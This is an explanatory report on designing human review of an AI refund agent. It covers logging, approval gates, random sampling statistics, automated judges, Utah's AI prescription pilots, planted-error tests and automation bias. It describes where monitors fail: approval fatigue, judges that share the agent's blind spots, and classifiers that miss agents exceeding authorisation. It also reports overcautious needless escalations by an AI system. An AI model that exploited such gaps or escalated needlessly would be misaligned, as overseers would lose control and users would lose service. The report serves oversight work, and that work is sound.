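Clause 8 separates required from recommended information, but VDE summarises the two together. The summary lists error codes and messages, severity, the level of impact, the context in the system, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. It also lists what happened next, such as retries, fallback measures, notices to users, escalation and recovery. This information would help an engineer reconstruct a failed call to the payment tool, but it would help less with the kettle, where every call succeeded and the amount was wrong. The summary omits why a case came up for review and what the right answer would have been, so the retailer would need its own fields for those.

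The draft makes risk the main basis for deciding what to log. Where applicable, technical documentation must justify the criteria for logging an event, specify how the system interacts with human controllers and state what happens if the log's memory overflows. Logging more adds cost and can slow the system down. According to the introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". A retailer should expect to add fields to its review record, and should number each version of the form so that an analyst doesn't mistake a field that didn't exist in March for one that reviewers left empty.

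According to VDE's summary of clause 9, organisations should keep long term only the logs they need for regulatory or legal purposes, in persistent storage with secure backups. The organisation sets rules for who can read, write or delete entries. A third party can have access only if it has permission and can guarantee confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as secure storage and deletion once it no longer needs the logs. These conditions would matter to the retailer if the agent's supplier asked for traces to investigate a fault.

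### The UK Information Commissioner's toolkit

The ICO toolkit is more specific than the draft about reviewers' decisions. It says organisations should log when a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, "including the reasons why". A separate part of the toolkit, on preventing reviewers from introducing errors into an AI system's later decisions, says organisations should log reviewers' decisions, what reviewers did to challenge or override the system, and what they considered in reaching the final decision.

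The log of overrides would show the retailer what its reviewers objected to and why, but not how many cases they accepted or whether they had good grounds for accepting them. The retailer needs the wider log for that. A reviewer who approves a €900 refund at the gate could write "no earlier refunds, serial number matches the order", which an adjudicator could check. Writing such a note for all 1,000 cases would take a lot of review time, so the retailer might ask for it only on large refunds and a sample of the rest.

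Several of the toolkit's other expectations would be hard to meet without fields that it doesn't list. Under the toolkit, organisations should document their sampling method and sample size, which the selection fields would support case by case. They should also be able to re-review or overturn decisions, for instance if there is "one rogue human reviewer", and they can't find that person's decisions unless each record identifies its reviewer. The toolkit also calls for a manageable caseload with enough time for each task, and recording how long reviews take provides some evidence of this. If an outside company does the reviewing, the organisation should check that the reviews happen at the right stages, which requires recording when the agent acted and when the review took place.

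The ICO presents these measures as "ways to meet our expectations", so other measures may also be acceptable. It is concerned that, without meaningful review, people may be unable to exercise their right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. A kettle refund is probably far too minor for that right to apply. The same kind of log would matter more legally if the agent were deciding on loans.

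### Privacy of customers and reviewers

The fields that make a record useful can also make it intrusive. A trace contains the customer's name, address and messages, and people often share more than they need to, such as mentioning an illness when they want a kettle replaced quickly. Review records also hold a minute-by-minute account of an employee's working day.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires organisations to identify their security and privacy requirements, and to protect information in a way that accounts for the different purposes for which people use logs. This gives the retailer a good reason to store review records separately from traces. An analyst counting the errors that came from ignored refunds needs the category, the versions and the selection fields, but not the customer's address, while an adjudicator needs the trace. Reviewers can undermine this separation by pasting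 customers' messages into the free-text reason, so they should refer to a step in the trace instead of quoting it.

Deleting traces sooner than review records reduces the amount of personal data in storage. But once the retailer deletes the kettle trace, it can still count the error but can no longer check whether R07 was right. For cases in the regression set, engineers can make a copy with an invented name and address but the original price, dates and earlier refund. They have to check that their changes don't alter the right answer. For example, moving the purchase date by a month to disguise the customer could put the kettle outside the returns period, which would make the correct refund zero.

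Replacing names with numbers protects reviewers only partly. The draft defines de-identification as a process after which nobody can identify the individual "directly or indirectly". R07 doesn't meet that test if a manager can identify the reviewer by comparing the review times with the staff rota, which would take a few minutes in a team of five. The retailer could let only one person, outside the reviewers' line of management, see the list that links numbers to names. That person would consult it only when a re-review or extra training required it.

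How managers use the times also affects the quality of the records. Ranking reviewers by speed gives them a reason to accept the agent's output without opening the trace, while penalising short reviews gives them a reason to leave finished cases open on the screen. The retailer could give managers only weekly team totals, which are enough to show whether the caseload is manageable, and use the times for individual cases only in investigations. Reviewers should be able to see their own records and add corrections, but not delete or overwrite entries, because the retailer may later need to know what they originally decided.

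## Choosing which outputs people review

The kettle's review record lists a nightly flag as the reason for selection and 0.2 as the probability of selection. The retailer has to set both before a reviewer opens any trace. Its staff can read only one case in 20, so how they choose cases largely determines which errors they find.

A case can reach a person in four ways. Software may hold the agent's action at an approval gate, a trigger such as a complaint may flag the case afterwards, the agent may hand the case over, or the retailer may select it at random. Gates and triggers depend on someone predicting what a risky or wrong case looks like, and handovers depend on the agent detecting its own difficulty, but random selection depends on neither.

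### Approval gates

At a gate, software intercepts the agent's call to the payment tool. The rule for which calls to hold should be in program code, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction to ask first. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer-service agent that divides the work this way. Its language model chooses whether to answer, ask for more detail or hand over to a person, while code limits the number of clarifying questions and enforces the handover rules. The software also needs a default for payments that nobody reviews in time, and the safe one is to keep holding them.

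In the example week, reviewers find that 25 of the 500 large refunds are wrong and correct them before any money is paid. The kettle's €60 was too small to trigger the gate. A €900 refund that the agent wrongly refused wouldn't trigger it either, because the agent doesn't call the payment tool when it refuses a refund. The retailer could close that gap by basing the gate on the amount the customer asks for, but reviewers would then have more cases to check.

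### Triggers

Triggers for review include complaints, anomalies such as a refund larger than the price, low confidence scores, and poor marks from an automated judge (a language model that scores or flags an agent's outputs against written criteria). Reviewers read 200 of the 1,500 flagged cases and find 40 wrong. At one error for every five cases read, using triggers takes far less review work per error than the other methods.

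Complaints miss errors that are in the customer's favour or that the customer doesn't notice. Somebody who receives €40 too much has no reason to write in, and somebody wrongly refused a refund may believe the refusal was correct. FINOS's *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, adds that users often stop giving feedback when the effort seems to outweigh the effect, which can leave the remaining feedback unrepresentative. A fall in complaints may therefore mean that the agent has improved or that customers have given up. FINOS also suggests using signs people give unintentionally, such as rephrasing a question right after an unsatisfactory answer. The retailer could flag any customer who writes again about the same order within a day.

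An automated check finds the pattern its author had in mind. The nightly program catches overpayments, but a refund of zero always passes.

### Escalation by the agent

An agent escalates when it stops and passes the case to a person. At the retailer, support staff decide escalated cases, so these cases aren't among the 20,000 and don't use any of the 1,000 reviews. Escalation suits cases where the customer's account conflicts with the order record or the returns policy doesn't cover them. It didn't help in the kettle case, because the agent received the record of the earlier refund and paid in full anyway.

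In a pilot in the US state of Utah, physicians checked both the cases an AI system escalated and those it didn't, which gives some idea of how often escalation fails. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results for Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious, and they agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician looked at cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals.

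Those percentages imply that, in every 100 cases, the system rightly escalated about 19 and recommended renewal in another two to six that it should have escalated. It therefore missed about 10% of the cases that needed a person if a miss requires both physicians to object, and about 25% if one objection is enough. The lower figure is probably too low, because the second physician saw only cases to which the first had objected, and so could only raise the measured agreement with the system. The sample was also small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, although the state has started an independent review.

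Needless escalations made up nearly 9% of all cases. At that rate, the refund agent would hand support staff about 1,700 cases a week that it could have decided. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the pilot's first review, which called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Reducing needless escalations this way may increase misses, so the company would have to measure both after each adjustment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

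### Why some reviews have to be random

Suppose the retailer allows 60 days for returning furniture, but the agent applies the usual 30. It politely refuses later returns and cites the policy. No payment reaches the gate, the nightly program flags nothing, few customers complain, and the agent has no reason to escalate. Someone could easily write a check for this error, but only after learning that it exists.

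A random sample can reveal the error because every case has a known chance of selection, whatever is wrong with it. Software should draw the sample from the complete list of cases, including refusals. If reviewers instead read whatever came in on Monday morning, each case's chance of selection is no longer known.

Random samples are poor at finding rare errors quickly. If the furniture mistake affects 18 of the 18,000 unflagged cases each week, a weekly sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Over ten weeks the chance rises to 95%. Once a reviewer has found one, engineers can search the stored traces for the rest and add a check, so that triggers catch later cases with less effort than random sampling.

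### Estimating the agent's error rate

After the kettle refund, the retailer moved 100 of its weekly reviews from flagged cases to the random sample, which lowers a flagged case's chance of review from 0.2 to about 0.13. Software picks the cases at random within each group below. Staff time is calculated at four minutes a case.

| Group | Cases | Reviewed | Wrong | Estimated errors in the group | Staff time |
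|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large refunds | 500 | 500 | 25 | 25 | 33 h 20 min |
| Flagged cases | 1,500 | 200 | 40 | 300 | 13 h 20 min |
| All others | 18,000 | 300 | 3 | 180 | 20 h |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,000 | 68 | 505 | 66 h 40 min |

Pooling the reviews gives 68 errors in 1,000 cases, or 6.8%, which again overstates the rate, so each group needs weighting by its size. If group h has N<sub>h</sub> cases, of which reviewers read n<sub>h</sub> and find x<sub>h</sub> wrong, and N is the number of cases in all groups together, then

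estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ N<sub>h</sub> × (x<sub>h</sub>/n<sub>h</sub>)

For the retailer this is (25 + 300 + 180)/20,000, or 2.5%.

The estimate would vary from one random draw to another. Writing p<sub>h</sub> for x<sub>h</sub>/n<sub>h</sub>, its standard error is

(1/N) × √( Σ N<sub>h</sub>² × (1 − n<sub>h</sub>/N<sub>h</sub>) × p<sub>h</sub>(1 − p<sub>h</sub>)/(n<sub>h</sub> − 1) )

The term in n<sub>h</sub>/N<sub>h</sub> is zero for large refunds because reviewers read all of them, so they add no sampling error. The standard error is about 40 errors for the flagged cases and about 103 for the other 18,000 cases, which combine to give a standard error of 110. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, giving 505 ± 216 errors, or an error rate of roughly 1.4% to 3.6%.

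Even that is a little optimistic, because the formula works badly when a sample contains only three errors. An exact calculation for three errors in 300 puts the true rate among the 18,000 between 0.2% and 2.9%, or 37 to 520 errors a week. If the other groups' rates match their estimates, the upper figure would bring the agent's overall rate to 4.2%. A manager can therefore learn almost nothing from a rise in the estimate from 2.5% one week to 3% the next.

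Moving the 100 reviews narrowed the margin from about ±255 errors to ±216, but reviewers found about 19 fewer wrong refunds each week than they would have under the old split. A retailer should favour flagged cases if it mainly wants to correct mistakes for individual customers, and the random sample if it wants to know whether its agent is getting worse. Most will need some of both.

The random sample also provides an estimate of how much the triggers miss, which counting flagged cases alone cannot do. An estimated 480 errors are outside the gate, and 180 of them (38%) are in cases that nothing flagged. The exact limits for that share are 11% to 63%.

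### Staff time

The 1,000 reviews take nearly 67 hours, about two people's full-time work. Reading every case would take 1,333 hours, or 38 people reviewing for 35 hours a week each. Finding one error takes staff 80 minutes at the gate, 20 minutes among flagged cases, and 6 hours 40 minutes in the random sample.

The 20 hours spent on the random sample provide the only evidence about 90% of the agent's work, so cutting it would be a mistake, even though those figures make it look like the obvious place to save. Making the triggers more accurate would be a better way to save. Four in five flagged cases turn out to be fine, and reading all 1,500 would take 100 hours, so reviewers currently leave about 260 flagged errors unread. The retailer could group flagged cases by type of flag and review more cases from the types that are usually right, as long as it weights each type separately.

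### What a sample without serious errors shows

None of the three errors in the random sample was serious. The "rule of three" gives the highest rate of serious errors consistent with that result. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no serious errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

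For 300 cases, the limit is 1% at 95% confidence. At 18,000 cases a week, that would still allow up to 180 serious errors a week. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to read 3,000 random cases without finding a serious error, which would take ten weeks. The retailer could combine those weeks only if the agent and its workload stayed much the same. The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise the serious errors they read.

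Sample size also matters when comparing two agents. Wu and colleagues report a post-launch review of equal-sized samples of conversations from a new agent and the simpler system it replaced, judged by the same criteria. The new agent got 89.52% right and the old system 79.00%. Chance could easily produce a gap that wide with 50 conversations in each sample, but would be very unlikely to with 500.

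### Automated judges and confidence scores

A judge can read all 18,000 unflagged cases overnight and select the ones people should review. Its usefulness depends on its miss rate (the share of wrong outputs it passes) and its false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 70% of wrong cases and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. It would flag 126 of the estimated 180 errors and pass the other 54. It would also flag 891 correct cases. People would need 68 hours to read all 1,017 flagged cases, slightly more than the retailer's whole review budget, and seven out of eight would be false alarms.

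The misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because a judge that works from the same written policy as the agent will tend to miss the same problems. The agent's instructions didn't mention earlier refunds, so a judge given those instructions as its criteria would have passed the kettle payment. Giving the judge separately written criteria, and the full trace instead of the final reply, should help, but the retailer would have to measure how much.

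FINOS recommends that people check a sample of a judge's results, with a sample size that depends on how critical the use is. To measure misses, the sample has to include cases that the judge passed. The retailer could run a new judge on its 300 random cases each week and hide the judge's marks from reviewers. Reviewers would find about 30 errors in ten weeks. If the judge had passed nine of them, its estimated miss rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 49%. The interval is still wide after ten weeks, which is a reason not to replace the random sample with a judge after a short trial.

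Confidence scores take even less effort to collect, because the agent's own software produces them, either from the probabilities the model gives to its words or by having the model rate its answer. Low scores help identify cases where the model's output varies between several answers, but an agent that consistently applies a wrong rule may score highly every time. Scores from an agent's search component are also limited. In the system Wu and colleagues studied, the search component placed the right help article among its first 50 results for about 97% of 309 test questions, but ranked it first for only 56%. A later step chose among the results, so the agent's answers were wrong less often than the top-ranked article was, but a top rank would still have been a weak reason to skip review.

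### Relaxing review in stages

Reviewing every output before it takes effect is reasonable for a new agent but soon becomes expensive. Utah has published unusually specific rules for moving from full review to sampling. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the state had approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face, and the system chooses from a short list of approved creams and other topical treatments. Coded "hard stops" block or escalate patients outside safe limits, such as those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

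ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the stages as the company describes them.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the fact, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
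| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs from the company's account, describing one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The state's FAQ matches the company's account of two physicians, weekly reviews and a monthly 10% sample, so that version is more likely to be right. The binding protocol is in a schedule to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), and any change to it needs the written consent of all parties.

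In the second stage, physicians can no longer stop a bad prescription, but they still find every one they can recognise. In the third, they also lose most of their ability to find bad prescriptions. Side effects and escalations still bring a case to a physician, but a cream that doesn't work may cause neither, and a physician would then see the case only if it was in the 10% sample.

To move up a stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to give much confidence in the results. Agreement on 95 of 100 prescriptions is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%, and 100 patients without a serious event is still consistent with a true event rate of 3%. The state's FAQ refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot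 can advance, which 100 patients would supply only through repeat prescriptions.

The 10% sample has a related weakness, since precision depends far more on the number of cases reviewed than on their share of the total. If the system wrote 200 prescriptions a month, physicians would review 20, and even if they found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. For the refund agent, 10% of the unflagged cases would be 1,800 a week, six times as many as the retailer reads now. In both cases, a minimum number of reviews would work better than a percentage.

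The 95% threshold doesn't transfer well either. The retailer's reviewers agree with exactly 95% of large refunds at the gate, so a rule like Utah's would let the retailer stop approving them in advance, and 25 wrong payments a week would go out. The retailer should set its threshold before looking at the results, based on what an error costs and whether it can recover the money. It could then stop gating refunds for one type of product at a time, for instance after 300 gated refunds in a row without a serious error.

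Utah made a similar correction to the Doctronic pilot. Originally, the system could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Under the revised terms, each group of medications needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the state must still approve the move. The old rule would have let good results on common drugs count as evidence about rarely prescribed ones.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic programme, saying it had learned of the programme only after the system went live, Fierce Healthcare reports. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. About three months into the programme, practitioners were still authorising every request, according to an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had graded the reported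 disagreements between its system and clinicians by medical risk, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate". A retailer could also grade disagreements by severity, because an agreement rate alone counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally.

### Tightening review again

Under Utah's rules, human review can also increase again. A company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the system's authority to prescribe on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing everything, even if nobody has proved that the system was at fault.

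The retailer needs an equivalent for serious errors, and a second rule for gradual decline, which no single case will reveal. Its weekly random sample normally contains about three errors in 300. If it restored fuller review whenever a sample contained eight or more, it would get a false alarm about one week in a hundred. But if the true error rate doubled to 2%, the rule would have only about a one-in-four chance of being triggered each week, so detecting the change would take four weeks on average. Lowering the limit would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. Combining results from several weeks would also make small changes easier to detect.

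The retailer should tighten review after some changes, even before any error appears. A new model, revised instructions, a change to the payment tool, a new returns policy or a new kind of product all weaken the evidence that justified lighter review, because reviewers gathered it on a different agent, policy or product range. After such a change, the retailer could send every affected refund through the gate for a week or two, then return to sampling in steps. It should also look more closely when complaints or escalations suddenly fall, since the cause could be a broken complaint form rather than a better agent.

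Lighter review leaves more risk untreated, so the managers who accept that risk should approve any reduction in review and record the evidence for it. A reviewer who sees a problem, such as the agent paying unknown recipients, should be able to tighten review without waiting for their approval.

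## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The retailer's estimate that its agent gets 2.5% of cases wrong includes only the errors that reviewers recognised. If a reviewer misses a mistake in a trace, the case counts as correct and the agent appears more accurate than it is. To correct the estimate, the retailer has to measure how often its reviewers miss errors.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

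At the approval gate, reviewers override 25 of the 500 large refunds, or 5%. The same rate would result if the agent got 5% wrong and reviewers caught every error, if it got 10% wrong and they caught half, or if it got 25% wrong and they caught a fifth. Leaving aside correct refunds that reviewers reject by mistake, the override rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate, so it isn't enough to determine either one.

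EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the data protection regulator for the EU's institutions, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This high rate may reflect justified trust in the tool, but it raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves.

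Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If the rate fell from 5% to 3% after a model update, the agent might have improved, the reviewers might have grown tired, or the remaining errors might have become harder to see.

### Double review

In double review, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's verdict. Suppose the retailer has a second reviewer repeat 200 reviews of large refunds and flagged cases, which takes an extra 13 hours 20 minutes.

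| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First reviewer: wrong | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| First reviewer: right | 6 | 172 | 178 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The reviewers agree on 184 cases, or 92%. Much of that agreement would arise by chance, because both call most cases right. The first says "wrong" in 11% of cases and the second in 9%. If each chose cases at random at those rates, both would say "wrong" in 0.11 × 0.09 = 1% of cases and "right" in 0.89 × 0.91 = 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

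κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>e</sub>) = (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. With 200 cases the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.76, so a change of 0.1 between months could easily be sampling noise. Kappa also tends to be lower where errors are rarer, even if reviewers are just as careful, so the retailer should compare it only between similar mixes of cases. Of the 28 cases that at least one reviewer judged wrong, both judged only 12 wrong, and managers may find this simpler figure more telling.

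The same table gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If every "wrong" verdict is correct and the reviewers miss errors independently, the 18 errors the second reviewer found are a fair sample of all the errors. The first reviewer found 12 of those 18, or two-thirds, and 22 errors altogether, so there should be about 33 in total, five more than the pair found between them. Neither assumption is safe. Some of the 16 disputed verdicts will be false alarms, which adjudication can settle. Errors that are hard to see also tend to escape both reviewers, so five is probably too low. For example, if the review page doesn't show earlier refunds, both reviewers will pass every case like the kettle, and their verdicts will agree.

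Reviewers may also agree because they are following the same AI suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 paid annotators in a preregistered experiment (with hypotheses fixed in advance). In the main part, groups of five labelled the themes of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination. Some worked unaided. Others saw a language model's suggested labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen.

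When annotators worked unaided, a majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed for the same excerpts. When they could see the proposals, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the labels were presented. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

This also raised GPT-4's measured performance. Its average F1, a measure that combines how many of its labels were right with how many of the right labels it found, was 0.47 against the unaided majorities and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the whole gain came from the change in the human labels used to score it. The annotators were not specialists and the task was subjective, so the effect should be weaker for refunds, where the policy usually gives one right answer. But the retailer's reviewers also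 see the agent's decision, and their verdicts are used in both the agent's error rate and its regression set. For double review, the retailer could hide the agent's decision from at least one of the two reviewers.

### Planted errors

A more direct test, which the UK regulator's toolkit also suggests, is to put cases with known mistakes into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security has long done this with threat image projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. Software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found them.

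The retailer can copy stored traces with confirmed errors, change the customers' details and plant the copies among ordinary cases. Approving a planted case must not send money or a message to anyone, and analysts must exclude these cases when they calculate the agent's error rate. Reviewers should know that the retailer plants errors, but not which cases are planted. The set should include wrongly refused refunds as well as overpayments, because reviewers need to catch both.

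Suppose the retailer plants ten errors a week in its random sample for five weeks, and reviewers catch 35 of the 50, a detection rate of 70%. The 3 errors they found in 300 genuine cases imply a true error rate of 1%/0.7, or about 1.4%. Among the 18,000 unflagged cases, that is about 257 errors a week instead of 180. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 55% to 82%, which adds to the much larger uncertainty from having found only three errors.

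If reviewers at the gate also catch 70% of errors, their 25 overrides imply about 36 wrong refunds a week, and they approve the other 11. At that catch rate, reviewers would also have to read about 4,300 random cases without finding a serious error, instead of 3,000, to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000.

This correction assumes that reviewers never call a correct case wrong. If they sometimes do, the formula is

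true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, an observed error rate of 1% implies a true rate of about 0.7%, so the correction would lower the estimate instead of raising it. A senior reviewer can confirm three errors a week in a few minutes. Measuring false alarms also identifies reviewers who reject nearly everything, since they would look perfect if judged only on the planted errors they catch.

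The 70% is probably too high. EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, and ten planted errors roughly triple the share of wrong cases in a sample of 300. The retailer can also plant only the kinds of mistakes it knows about. No planted case would have tested for the wrong returns period on furniture before someone noticed the agent applying it.

### Review time

Very short recorded review times are a warning sign, but longer ones don't show that a reviewer judged independently. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators took longer per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions than without them (66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54), partly because they had an extra question to answer, but they still followed the suggestions.

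In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked for better signs of attention by recording the gaze, heart activity, and mouse and keyboard use of 36 people as each completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Participants' activity and confidence were poor guides to whether they had examined the right thing.

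Most of a refund agent's errors are silent in this sense, because every tool call succeeds and the reply reads well. The retailer could use how long each review took to choose which reviews to check, for instance by having a second person re-review some of the fastest approvals. It could also compare how long reviewers spent on the planted errors they caught with how long they spent on the ones they missed. If the times were the same, giving reviewers more time would be unlikely to help much.

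### Automation bias in professional work

Expertise only partly protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

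| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, and its error rate was artificial, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to a working clinic. Still, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

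Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved overall performance. Experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. Under time pressure this happened no more often, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

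*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinical work, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying, from a more realistic setting than the mammogram experiment. But similar notes don't show whether the physicians noticed when the chatbot was wrong, and the retailer needs to know whether its reviewers notice such errors.

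### Approval fatigue

Coding agents are a closer parallel to the approval gate. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

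Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors, as with the retailer's gate. Anthropic therefore ran a planted-error test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share blocked was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

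An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped only six that it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic was arguing that the classifier should replace routine approvals. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little at stake, and people protecting their own files or their employer's money may do better. The classifier did worse on a harder test in the earlier post, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Despite these caveats, the steep decline over a session is a reason for concern about any gate that sends people a long run of similar requests.

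The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than errors, but people evidently engage more with one substantial decision than with dozens of small ones. Another Anthropic study, described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. People who approve fewer steps may therefore still be supervising the agent in a different way.

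### Ben Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that, according to the evidence, people can't do what the policies ask. He argued that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human overseer as a safeguard without fixing the algorithm.

EDPS describes an example of this, Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. The retailer would make the same mistake on a smaller scale if, because a person approves each large refund, it accepted an agent that got 7% of them wrong.

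One reply is that working conditions are often at fault, and organisations can change them. In Poland, job centre advisers had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. EDPS, drawing on Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a way to intervene, access to relevant information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. It also asks organisations to give reviewers enough time.

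But time and authority may not be enough. EDPS also describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A retailer's reviewer might notice an overpayment more quickly than a wrongly refused refund, which is another reason to plant both kinds of error.

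A second reply is to require evidence that oversight works. Walter (2023) argues that organisations should use human overseers only when those overseers have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for compulsory testing, citing an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs validation like any other.

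We accept most of Green's evidence, but the conclusion that people can't do the task seems too general. Detection ranged from 13.6% among Anthropic's testers to nearly all visible failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, so it depends heavily on the task. Green's point about legitimacy is harder to answer. At 70% detection, the retailer's gate stops 25 wrong refunds a week and lets 11 through. The gate is well worth having, but the retailer should show the managers who accept the remaining risk that 11 get through, and it shouldn't tell them or its customers that a person catches the agent's mistakes.

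### Checklists and effectiveness tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking oversight, with Article 14 of the EU AI Act as its main example. An auditor with a checklist asks whether overseers have had training, have been told about automation bias, and have a stop button. An effectiveness test has overseers monitor a system for a set time and measures whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

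Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but an organisation can pass one while its reviewers miss most errors. Effectiveness tests directly measure how well reviewers catch errors, but they need expertise in research methods and their findings may not apply in other settings. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them. Some duties lack a clear right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear result.

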